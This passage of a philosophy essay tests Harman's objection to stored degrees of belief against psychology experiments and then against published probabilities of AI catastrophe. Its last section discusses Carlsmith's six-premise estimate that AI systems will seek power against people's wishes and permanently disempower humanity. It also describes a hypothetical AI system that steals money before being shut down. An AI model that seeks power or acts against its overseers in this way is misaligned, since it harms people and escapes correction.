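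Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. In her earlier paper, Staffel distinguished a degree of belief from an outright belief about a probability, but in 2019 she used "credence" for any attitude that represents uncertainty, including the belief that something is likely. In this broader sense, Harman accepted that people reason with degrees of belief when he allowed explicit beliefs about probabilities. He could describe the tennis fan as having only outright beliefs, one of which is that rain is 80 per cent likely.

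Harman disagrees more substantially with Clarke and Greco about what outright belief is. For Harman, a belief is either in memory or not, and a person should not give it up if they could rationally reinstate it at once. On Clarke's and Greco's view, Huey stops believing that dice always land on a face when Scrooge offers the bet, and may believe it again as soon as Scrooge leaves. Harman could reply that the belief stays in Huey's memory, and that he only stops relying on it while the bet is on offer. This seems a more natural description, since Huey doesn't have to relearn anything afterwards. But then something besides the stored belief has to explain when he relies on it, and an obvious candidate is his sense of how likely he is to be wrong.

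Greco doubts that an unlimited mind could do without outright belief. A mind that never ruled anything out, and never had to add a possibility it had missed, would need a complete list of possible theories from the start. There may be no such list, because for any language used to state theories, there might be a richer one that allows further distinctions. If so, even a mind with unlimited memory might have to take some things for granted and revise them later, and Harman's case for outright belief would not depend entirely on human limitations.

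Whether these views contradict Harman's claim about explicit degrees of belief depends on what people store in memory according to each view. Pseudo-conditionalization most naturally suggests that people store background degrees of belief and derive their outright beliefs from them, which is the reverse of Harman's picture. Staffel points out that its defenders need not accept this, since they can claim only that people's attitudes change as if they stored such degrees. On Greco's and Weisberg's accounts, people form degrees of belief when a question comes up, so they don't need to store them. Harman could accept that and still object to calling outright belief a degree of belief of 1, since on his view people store the outright belief rather than a degree.

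## What experiments show about how people hold uncertainty

Harman's claim that people reason with outright beliefs can be treated as a hypothesis in psychology. Suppose a walker sees something furry in the distance and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is a rabbit and a 30 per cent chance that it is a skunk. Suppose also that 80 per cent of rabbits hop but only 2 per cent of skunks do. The probability that this animal will hop is

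0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566

A walker who treated "probably a rabbit" as "a rabbit" would say 0.8. If skunks turned out to hop as often as rabbits, this walker would have no reason to change their answer, but the calculated answer would rise to 0.8. Psychologists can therefore test for the two ways of reasoning by varying what people know about the less likely possibility and seeing whether their predictions change.

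### Predicting from the likeliest category

*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) describes one of the influential experiments that Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross published in 1994. Participants saw coloured shapes that several children had supposedly drawn. A child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles. When participants were told about a new triangle, nearly all of them said that Bob had probably drawn it, and they put their confidence at about 60 per cent. They then predicted its colour from Bob's drawings alone, ignoring the 40 per cent chance that another child had drawn it.

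Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012) report in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* that, across such experiments, changing the properties of the most likely category changed people's predictions, but changing those of a less likely category generally did not. In Ross and Murphy's *Category-based predictions*, people used only one category even when the experimenters emphasised that the correct category was uncertain.

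The pattern has exceptions. Murphy and Ross came to see a weakness in the early method, which inferred from the absence of an effect that people used one category. *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* introduced a way to classify each individual answer and found that people did combine categories under some conditions. Other experiments found that people were more likely to consider several categories when the categories were dangerous. People can also predict a triangle's colour without thinking about who drew it, by recalling the colours of the other triangles.

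Uncertainty about categories may be a special case. An animal is either a rabbit or a skunk, which might encourage people to pick one. A test of Harman's claim needs to examine other kinds of uncertainty.

### Treating a likely explanation as certain

Johnson, Merchant and Keil studied how people reason when they are uncertain about a cause. In one of their stories, Crescent Lake has lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails make a lake lose both. Scuta snails make it lose only the sculpin and aspera snails only the crayfish, so the two together would also explain the losses. People usually prefer the simpler explanation, which here is juga snails. Participants also read whether bacteria "usually" or "occasionally" proliferate in a lake with juga snails, and in a lake with both scuta and aspera snails. They then estimated the probability that Crescent Lake had the bacteria.

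The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 112 passed the comprehension checks. The main analysis covers the 78 of these who chose the simpler explanation in all three stories they read. The other experiments varied how participants could tell which explanation was more likely. The table includes two more experiments from the first author's doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (Johnson 2017). The last three columns give the average estimate, in per cent, of how likely the further effect was to occur.

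| Why one explanation seemed likelier | People analysed | "Occasionally" on both explanations | "Usually" only on the likelier one | "Usually" only on the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was simpler | 78 | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| It was simpler, and participants estimated how likely each was | 72 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| It predicted nothing that remained unchecked | 50 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
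| It was true of 65% of similar lakes | 73 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 55.9 |
| The story gave it a 65% chance | 91 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, with "usually" given as 80% and "occasionally" as 20% | 72 | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

In the first five experiments, participants used what they knew about the more likely explanation but showed no sign of using what they knew about its rival. Participants in the second experiment had just rated the rival 34 per cent likely on average. That is far higher than the small chances of error that many philosophers think outright belief lets people ignore.

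The results also count against one simple version of the sampling account. If each participant had imagined a single lake at random, about a third would have imagined one with the less likely snails. Individual answers would have been extreme, but the group's average would have changed when the rival explanation did. The average did not change, so participants seem to have systematically chosen the more likely explanation.

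In the last experiment, participants had every number they needed, and their average estimate rose from 34 to 48 per cent when the less likely explanation made the effect usual, so they knew that this explanation mattered. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people given all the figures may treat the question as a maths problem instead of reasoning as they ordinarily do. Even so, their estimates for the three conditions, 34, 65 and 48 per cent, were all too high. The correct answers are 20, 59 and 41.

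The other experiments also have weaknesses. In the second, people's estimates rose by about 10 points when the effect was common under the likelier explanation. Making it common under a rival explanation half as probable should have raised them by about 5 points, which is hard to detect with 72 people whose answers vary widely. The researchers also compared each person's answers with what that person's own probabilities implied, and found that people gave the rival too little weight. But the data were only 1.4 times as likely if people underweighted the rival as if they didn't.

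In the fifth experiment, participants estimated 66 per cent on average, even when the effect occurred only occasionally under both explanations. That is odd if "occasionally" means about 20 per cent, and some participants may have repeated the 65 per cent they had just read.

### Predictions about the stock market

Johnson's experiments on financial prediction give clearer results. Participants read that a foreign government was deciding whether to raise or cut public spending, and that its leader was worried about the distribution of wealth. On average, they put the probability of an increase at 83 per cent. They also read how each decision would affect the American stock market.

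When a rise in the market was unlikely whether spending increased or fell, the 63 people in the analysis gave it an average probability of 29 per cent. The average was 73 per cent when a rise was likely if spending increased. A decision to cut spending had a 17 per cent chance, so making a rise likely only if spending fell should have had about a fifth of that effect, or 9 points. It raised the average by less than 2 points, to 30 per cent. A similar experiment about individual companies' shares gave nearly the same averages.

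In another version, participants were told that the two decisions had probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and they predicted how much the market would change. The 91 people in the analysis expected a rise of 0.33 per cent when neither decision favoured the market, 3.57 per cent when the likelier decision did and 0.37 per cent when only the less likely one did. Someone asked to predict a value might reasonably give the most likely one, not an average, and so be right to ignore the 30 per cent chance. Johnson answers that this explains the result only if practically everyone read the question that way. That is reasonable, but the experiments that asked for a probability avoid the problem.

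Investing experience did not seem to help people use the less likely possibility. Across 266 participants in the financial experiments, the correlation between self-reported experience and such use was 0.02. But the participants were members of the public, and professional traders with money at stake might do better.

In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report eight studies suggesting that people treat an uncertain claim as simply true or false when they infer something else from it. They call this effect digitization. They propose that people have limited capacity to simulate hypothetical worlds, so people simulate just one and draw their conclusion from it.

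This explanation supports only part of Harman's position. A participant who gives juga snails a probability of 66 per cent assumes for one inference that the lake contains them, but doesn't believe it outright, just as someone who hears a 66 per cent forecast of rain doesn't believe outright that it will rain. So the experiments are evidence that people reason from one possibility at a time, but not that the beliefs they keep in memory are all-or-nothing. The results are also awkward for Harman's account of probability judgements. He allowed that people can reason from outright beliefs about probabilities. Many of these participants had such a belief available, that one explanation had a 65 per cent chance, but did not use it properly.

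### Deciding by stories

Johnson thinks people may treat uncertain claims this way to avoid a combinatorial explosion, which is close to Harman's reason for thinking that people rely on outright belief. In his example, someone wonders whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates. Congress may respond with a fiscal stimulus, a large bank may then change its reserves, and regulators may react to the bank. There are soon too many possible sequences of events to consider, and Johnson argues that people instead construct a plausible scenario and follow it.

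Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett developed this idea into conviction narrative theory in 2023. It concerns decisions for which people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. According to the theory, people adopt a story that feels right as an explanation of what has happened so far, use it to imagine the future, and choose by how they feel about that future. Without needing a probability at any stage, an investor might decide that a company is struggling because its founder left, picture it recovering under a new director, and buy shares because the prospect is exciting.

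Stories are not obviously easier to manage than probabilities, however. Finding the most probable story in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and Millgram's doubts about measuring coherence apply equally to finding the most coherent story. Defenders of the theory can say that people stop at the first story that feels right. This would save effort, but a Bayesian can also save effort by considering only a few cases, so the complexity argument doesn't favor stories over probabilities.

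The experiments on digitization also don't show that stories replace graded judgement. The participants who ignored the less likely snails had first compared the two explanations, and those who estimated the probabilities put these at 66 and 34 per cent. They seem to have compared the explanations by degree before following one story. Excitement about an imagined future can also come in degrees.

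### Reaching for an unseen target

People seem much better at using uncertainty when they move than when they answer questions. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert asked participants to reach towards a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the hand, but the experimenters shifted it sideways by a different amount on each reach, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, participants saw the cursor briefly, either clearly or as a more or less blurred cloud, or did not see it at all. They had to bring the cursor onto the target.

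The best estimate of the shift combines what the participant sees with what they have learned about shifts in general:

estimate = w × (shift as it looks) + (1 − w) × (average shift)

The weight w depends on how reliable the glimpse is. If s is the standard deviation of the shifts and b is that of the errors in seeing them,

w = s^2 / (s^2 + b^2)

Suppose the cursor seems to be 2 cm off, and errors in seeing it have a standard deviation of 0.25 cm. Then w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, and the best estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 cm. If a blurrier glimpse raises the standard deviation to 0.5 cm, w falls to 0.5 and the estimate to 1.5 cm. With no glimpse at all, the best estimate is the average of 1 cm.

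After about a thousand practice reaches, participants corrected their movements in roughly this way, relying on the glimpse when it was clear and moving towards the average shift as the glimpse became more blurred. Someone who always assumed the average shift would have ignored the glimpse, and someone who always trusted their eyes would have made the same correction however blurred it was. So the participants' nervous systems must have been sensitive to how uncertain the glimpse was, as well as to where the cursor seemed to be.

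Körding and Wolpert guarded against the possibility that participants had learned by trial and error how far to move for each degree of blur. They showed participants where the cursor ended up only on reaches with a clear glimpse, so participants had no direct way to learn the right correction for a blurred one.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show exactly what the brain stores. In their *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, Oaksford and Chater (2009) defend a probabilistic account of reasoning, but they warn that this kind of analysis describes the problem the mind solves without specifying its representations or algorithms. Many different mechanisms could solve the same problem. Oaksford and Chater also think that people can be sensitive to probabilities without being good at numerical problems. They point out that the retina performs elaborate calculations on an image, but nobody can use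 it to solve mathematics problems. This is also a reason not to judge all human reasoning by written puzzles.

A participant could do the reaching task by storing only two numbers, the average shift and its spread, and gauging how blurred the current glimpse was, so Harman's count of combinations hardly matters here. The experiment therefore shows that people can weigh uncertain information when a task has few variables, but not that they could do so for all their opinions at once.

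### Whether the arm's estimates are beliefs

Harman's claim is about beliefs, and it isn't clear that whatever guides a person's arm is a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) gives two marks that distinguish beliefs from other mental states that help produce them. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs, so they can say what they believe if asked. Beliefs also combine freely in inference, so almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich calls states without these marks subdoxastic.

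One of Stich's examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. If Julesz moved part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Something in the viewer must have registered the difference between the patterns, but the viewer knew only that some dots looked nearer. Similarly, speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, perhaps by using stored rules that they cannot state. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken after coming to believe that the rule is part of English grammar, but not merely from having it stored in the part of the mind that handles language.

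By these standards, the estimates in the reaching experiment are probably subdoxastic, since participants did not need to be able to say how variable the shifts were to do the task. There is also evidence that the arm's corrections do not combine freely with what a person knows. In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer rotated the direction of a cursor by 45 degrees and told participants exactly how to compensate, by aiming at a neighbouring target. The participants succeeded immediately, but their errors then grew because their movements began to correct automatically for a rotation they had already deliberately allowed for.

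Stich developed the distinction partly in reply to Harman. In *Thought* (1973), Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. He was willing to call that stimulation a belief, because the perceiver uses it "in the way one uses beliefs in inference". On this view, whatever represents the spread of the shifts in the reaching experiment would plausibly be a belief too. The experiment would then be evidence that people reason with stored degrees, contrary to what Harman later wrote in *Change in View* (1986).

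The later Harman therefore has good reason to accept Stich's distinction. Stich agrees that inference may well occur deep in perception, and concludes that inference can involve states other than beliefs. He thinks the distinction is more than verbal because the two kinds of state behave differently. If he is right, unconscious Bayesian processes in vision and movement are compatible with Harman's claim about how people revise their beliefs. They would still refute a broader claim that finite brains cannot use probabilities at all.

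Participants in the lake experiments could say that the less likely explanation had a 34 per cent chance, so their uncertainty had the first of Stich's marks of belief, which is that people have access to it. But it showed little of the second mark, at least in this task, because it had little influence on the next inference they drew, even though that inference depended on it.

In *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, Matteo Lisi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made two perceptual decisions in a row. The right answer to the second depended on whether the first had been correct, so people could use their doubt about the first in making the second. Participants did use their confidence to improve their performance, but not as well as an ideal Bayesian would have. A model with only a few levels of confidence explained their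 choices better than one in which confidence varied continuously. A few levels of confidence is intermediate between a number from 0 to 1 and a simple yes or no, and resembles sorting propositions into "doubtful", "likely" and "nearly certain".

### The information in a stated number

If people's confidence has only a few levels, the exact figures they give might be mostly noise. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to a few categories, like those American intelligence analysts express with phrases such as "very unlikely", and checked whether this made them less accurate.

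The researchers measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 6 per cent to a hundred events, of which 6 happen, and 19 per cent to another hundred, of which 19 happen. The average score for all 200 is about 0.105. If "very unlikely" covers everything from 5 to 20 per cent, and an analyst replaces all 200 forecasts with the midpoint of 12.5 per cent, the average becomes about 0.109, which is 4 per cent worse. The score gets worse because rounding discards a real difference between the two groups that the forecaster had detected. If the difference between 6 and 19 had been noise, rounding would have done no harm and might have helped.

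Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made the real forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result did not depend only on very high or low probabilities, or on events that were about to happen. It is strong evidence that people's figures can contain more information than a handful of verbal categories, at least when people make many forecasts and learn the outcomes. But because the result concerns large numbers of forecasts, it does not show that each forecaster could reliably tell 10 per cent from 11, or that every stated figure is equally informative.

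The result also doesn't show that forecasters had the numbers in memory before anyone asked. Someone who wants to know whether a president will lose office this year might recall that 3 of the last 50 presidents in similar countries did, and answer "6 per cent". That figure is informative because the records are, though the forecaster may have calculated it only seconds earlier. All-or-nothing beliefs can produce finely graded answers in this way. Even a few such beliefs can occur in many combinations, and a person could give a different probability for each combination. Forecasters may also look up their previous figure on a website or in a notebook before revising it, whether or not they remember it.

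Friedman and colleagues' finding counts against the idea that stated probabilities are meaningless, but Harman's objection doesn't depend on that idea. To establish that people store degrees of belief, an experimenter would have to show that a figure lasts between occasions and changes what people infer in the meantime. It wouldn't be enough for people to remember the sentence "my number is 10 per cent".

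Asking people how confident they are has limits. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, suggests letting participants choose between a number and a vaguer answer such as "highly confident", because the technical term "credence" may mean little to them. She also warns that these studies may reveal how people think about confidence rather than what confidence is. People naturally state some opinions as plain claims, such as "bribery is immoral", and others as probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance that a Democrat will win the next election. Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo, who give these examples, expected people with greater intellectual humility, who more readily admit that they may be wrong, to express more of their beliefs as probabilities. They found no such association across participants, whether among 279 students or in two nationally representative samples of 269 and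 270 people. How someone phrases an opinion may therefore be a poor guide to their general attitude to uncertainty.

### Psychological evidence for both kinds of belief

In *Belief In Psyontology*, Jonathan Weisberg (2020) reviews research in cognitive psychology and concludes that neither outright belief nor degree of belief is more basic than the other. He thinks the evidence supports two kinds of belief, one all-or-nothing and one graded, and that people who describe their beliefs in on/off terms are not just speaking loosely about their degrees of confidence.

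The experiments on digitization fit Weisberg's view reasonably well. The same people gave graded answers when asked how likely an explanation was, and then reasoned as if it were certain. A theory on which people have only outright beliefs could explain the graded answers as beliefs about probability, but it would then have to explain why people so often fail to use those beliefs in the next step. A theory on which people have only degrees of belief would have to explain why they ignore a one-in-three chance when they reason further. Weisberg's view allows for both the answers and the inferences, but it needs an account of when people use which kind of belief. The experiments provide some clues, since people considered more possibilities when the alternatives were dangerous or when they had all the figures in front of them.

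His conclusion counts more against Harman's claim about what kinds of belief exist than against Harman's claim about complexity. If graded beliefs are as basic as outright ones, Harman was wrong to explain all differences in confidence by outright beliefs and the ways people revise them. But people could have graded beliefs without storing exact probabilities and updating them by conditionalization, and none of these experiments found anyone doing that. The reaching task came closest, but its probabilities concerned a single quantity, and the system that used them was probably not one that handles beliefs.

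## What the objection implies for reported probabilities of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post supporting Coxon, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and the debate over "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, spread to lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. Harman's objection bears on what someone who gives such a figure could be reporting, and on what others can infer when the figure changes, but it can't settle whether Hubinger's figure is right.

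### Recent estimates

Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate as "greater than 10 percent," which gives only a lower limit. Someone could be more confident of a catastrophe than of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, yet have no opinion about how much more confident. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers current risks low, so the estimate must mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet.

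Other people have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites two more, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Studies in 2026 were still comparing their results with a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers of the 1,321 researchers who were asked one of that survey's questions about extinction.

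| Who | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | none stated |
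| 1,321 AI researchers | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated |

These figures are answers to different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone could accept Williams's figure of 70 per cent but think that regulation or a slowdown is 80 per cent likely and would certainly prevent extinction. They would then put the risk over those three years at 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent.

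Lists of estimates easily lose such differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes 46 per cent from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in a list introduced as estimates of extinction risk, though it also notes that definitions of "doom" vary. Christiano gave that figure in 2023 as the probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His probability that most humans would die in that period was 20 per cent.

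Reported probabilities also depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' average. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The organisers had also changed the question slightly and asked people to pick a range instead of writing a number. The gap between the researchers' median and mean shows that a minority of them gave answers far above 5 per cent.

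Language models can also give a probability, though nobody would say they have worried about AI for years. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models the 2023 question five times each and got answers of about 10 per cent. The models may have been repeating what people had written. Their answers look just like a human expert's, so readers can't tell from the figure alone how a person or a model arrived at it.

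### What a researcher might be reporting

Suppose a researcher says over dinner that the risk is 10 per cent. The researcher could be doing any of the following:

- reading out a number that they keep in memory and adjust as news comes in
- finding a number to fit how confident they feel
- stating an outright belief that the probability is 10 per cent
- giving the result of a calculation they have just made

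Harman's argument counts against the idea that the researcher is reading out a stored number. Remembering one number is easy, but updating it by conditionalization would require probabilities for a catastrophe in combination with whatever the researcher might learn about new models, chip exports, safety tests, elections and treaties. Nobody has shown that researchers store these probabilities, even in the compact form of a Bayesian network. If the researcher remembers "10 per cent" but doesn't update it this way, they have a belief about a probability, which Harman accepted that people can have.

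A researcher who gives a 10 per cent probability of AI catastrophe may have nothing more exact in mind than a feeling that 8 or 12 per cent might fit just as well, and may have chosen 10 because it is round. Such estimates are still informative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures ranging from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a gap too large for rounding to explain. Someone who knew only these two numbers could predict which researcher was more likely to support halting AI development.

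What a person believes outright about a probability can differ from what they feel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for years, recalls in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that many of the people he met early on accepted the arguments but in their guts still expected life to go on as normal. Such a person could sincerely say "10 per cent" without feeling 10 per cent confident that there will be a catastrophe. They could also have taken the figure from someone else. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was assessing a figure already in circulation when he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported.

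Hinton's case also shows how little one can learn from a bare list of estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his estimate at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50 per cent. He may have changed his mind, answered different questions, or given his personal impression on one occasion and allowed for other people's opinions on another. Follow-up questions would help to distinguish a calculation or a survey result from a feeling expressed as a number. Someone who made a calculation can give its inputs, and someone who trusts a survey can name it, but someone translating a feeling may be unable to do either.

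### Carlsmith's six factors

Carlsmith (2021) gives the clearest example of a calculation made for the occasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe. He loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

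| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 30% | 50% |
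| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 85% | 100% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Six yes/no propositions have 64 possible combinations, so a full joint distribution over them takes 63 numbers. Carlsmith needs only six because he wants the probability of just one combination, in which every premise is true. He doesn't have to consider, for instance, how hard it would be to build safe systems if nobody had a reason to build any. A person can easily carry out this explicit calculation with probabilities, and it fits Harman's allowance for special cases.

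However, the six numbers are of limited use for updating on new evidence. If it becomes feasible to build such systems, Carlsmith can drop the 65 per cent, and the other factors multiply to 7.9 per cent. But suppose an AI system steals money and engineers then shut it down. The theft suggests that systems do seek power, while the shutdown suggests that people can correct them, and the publicity might make companies more careful. To conditionalize on the theft, Carlsmith would need probabilities for such a theft with and without a later catastrophe, which he never assigned. He could instead reconsider the six premises in light of the theft and choose new figures.

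The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. The last two columns of the table lower and raise every factor by ten points, with the final factor capped at 100. Few people could say with confidence that a premise like the third deserves 40 per cent and not 30 or 50, yet the result in the high column is nearly eight times the result in the low one. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave a range from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He adds that his central estimate varied from about 1 to 10 per cent "depending on my mood" and on which considerations came to mind.

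He calculated his 5 per cent, but he seems to have chosen most of the inputs by putting a number on how confident he felt. He introduces each with the words "I'm going to say". Multiplying the inputs exactly can't make the result any more reliable than the judgements behind them.

Splitting the story into steps may introduce its own bias. Someone who won't give any premise more than 90 per cent can't give six premises together more than 53 per cent, or twelve more than 28 per cent, however strong the case for each. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 4.6 per cent. He also restated the argument as a case for expecting things to go well. The versions agree closely, but he had tried to make his figures consistent across them, so their agreement is weak evidence that he believed 5 per cent all along. He also notes that a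 catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for this.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new values for the factors. Raising the third and fifth from 40 to 57 per cent each would be enough, but so would many other changes. In 2023 he wrote that he had noticed a conflict soon after publishing. His figures implied about 92 per cent confidence that humanity would avoid this kind of catastrophe if the systems in question were developed. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant.

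The calculation was therefore useful despite its rough inputs, because it showed that two of Carlsmith's own judgements conflicted, though not which one he should give up. He trusted his imagined future reaction more than his earlier number, but someone with a phobia of flying would be wise to trust the number. By November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith was giving a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no date and doesn't depend on the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 per cent.

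### Different figures on different days

Christiano reported similar variation in his own estimates in 2023, saying he might give 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. New evidence sometimes explained the change, but normally the numbers were an imprecise expression of a belief that shifted from day to day. He advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

If a person stored a probability and changed it only by conditionalization, today's probability would have to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. If the figure is 33 per cent, there can be at most a 50 per cent chance that it will ever reach 66, because otherwise the average would be above 33. Once it has reached 66, a similar argument gives at most a 51 per cent chance that it will ever return to 33. The chance of going up and back five times is then at most about one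 in a thousand. Someone who expects such swings as a matter of course is therefore not describing Bayesian updates.

The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and that different considerations are salient at different times. Suppose a researcher knows five equally strong reasons for worry and five for reassurance, and thinks of three at random whenever somebody asks about the risk. All three will be reasons for worry one time in twelve, and all three will be reasons for reassurance just as often. The researcher could therefore sound pessimistic one day and optimistic another without any change in what they know.

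This fits the view that people reason within small worlds and form degrees of belief when a question comes up. It also fits Harman's view, because each of the ten reasons could be an outright belief. It doesn't fit a single number that persists between conversations. A stable average of Christiano's reports would be no evidence of a stored number, because the average would be equally stable if he had only the ten reasons in memory. A defender of stored degrees could still say that he has a steady underlying probability and reports it with random errors, in which case averaging his reports would recover it.

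### When the figure changes

If people did conditionalize, we could use their reported probabilities to measure how strongly the news supported their change of view. Suppose a researcher says 5 per cent in spring and 10 per cent in autumn. The odds of a catastrophe have risen from 1:19 to 1:9, so under conditionalization the summer's news must have been about 2.1 times (19/9) as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. But when Carlsmith's estimate goes from 1 to 10 per cent because of his mood, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, the same change that would result from news 11 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't.

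Few people have assigned a probability in advance to a catastrophe combined with a new model, a resignation and a failed treaty. After such news, they more plausibly reconsider the whole question and make a new estimate. The difference between the old and new estimates then reflects the news, but also whatever else they thought about that day, the wording of the question, and any mistakes they notice in their earlier reasoning.

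Carlsmith gives an example of how someone can overreact to news they expected. In 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, he imagined a person who was 80 per cent confident that it would be "scary smart". Asked from a distance, this person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. The overall figure is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

The model then arrives and is as clever as expected, and the person's estimate jumps to 50 per cent. Their earlier figures implied that it should be 20 per cent. If they had meant 50 per cent all along, their earlier overall estimate should have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 per cent.

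The inconsistency could cost them money. Suppose they had agreed to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. The ticket would pay $100 if there was a catastrophe, assuming that anyone could collect. By their earlier figures it would be worth $20, so they expected a profit. They now value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

The person in Carlsmith's example did have a conditional probability in advance, as Harman's argument requires, but it had little influence on what they thought when the condition came true. Carlsmith believes he has made mistakes of this kind. He expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when they did. He recommends imagining future systems vividly now, so that today's probability already accounts for them. This may reduce the problem for large, foreseeable developments, but it can't cover every combination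 of events, and an imagined reaction to a future machine may be as unreliable as any other feeling.

Changed figures don't always show incoherence. In another example from Grace, someone in a boat is 80 per cent confident that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that 10 per cent of waterfalls are big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can likewise expect to become more worried as it approaches. But the initial estimates determine the size of the rise, so a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50 per cent on seeing no sign must be responding to something else.

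A coherent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, which also means it can double at most half the time. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year. He considers whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, and thinks he may have been wrong at the start.

Sticking to an old figure for the sake of consistency would be a mistake. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, thinks again, and says one in 10^40. Under the rule, the chance of such a rise was at most one in ten billion. This shows that the person never had carefully worked-out expectations about their future answers, and was only making what Carlsmith calls "number-noises". As he says, estimates of AI risk deserve more respect than this, but they may not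 come with such expectations either.

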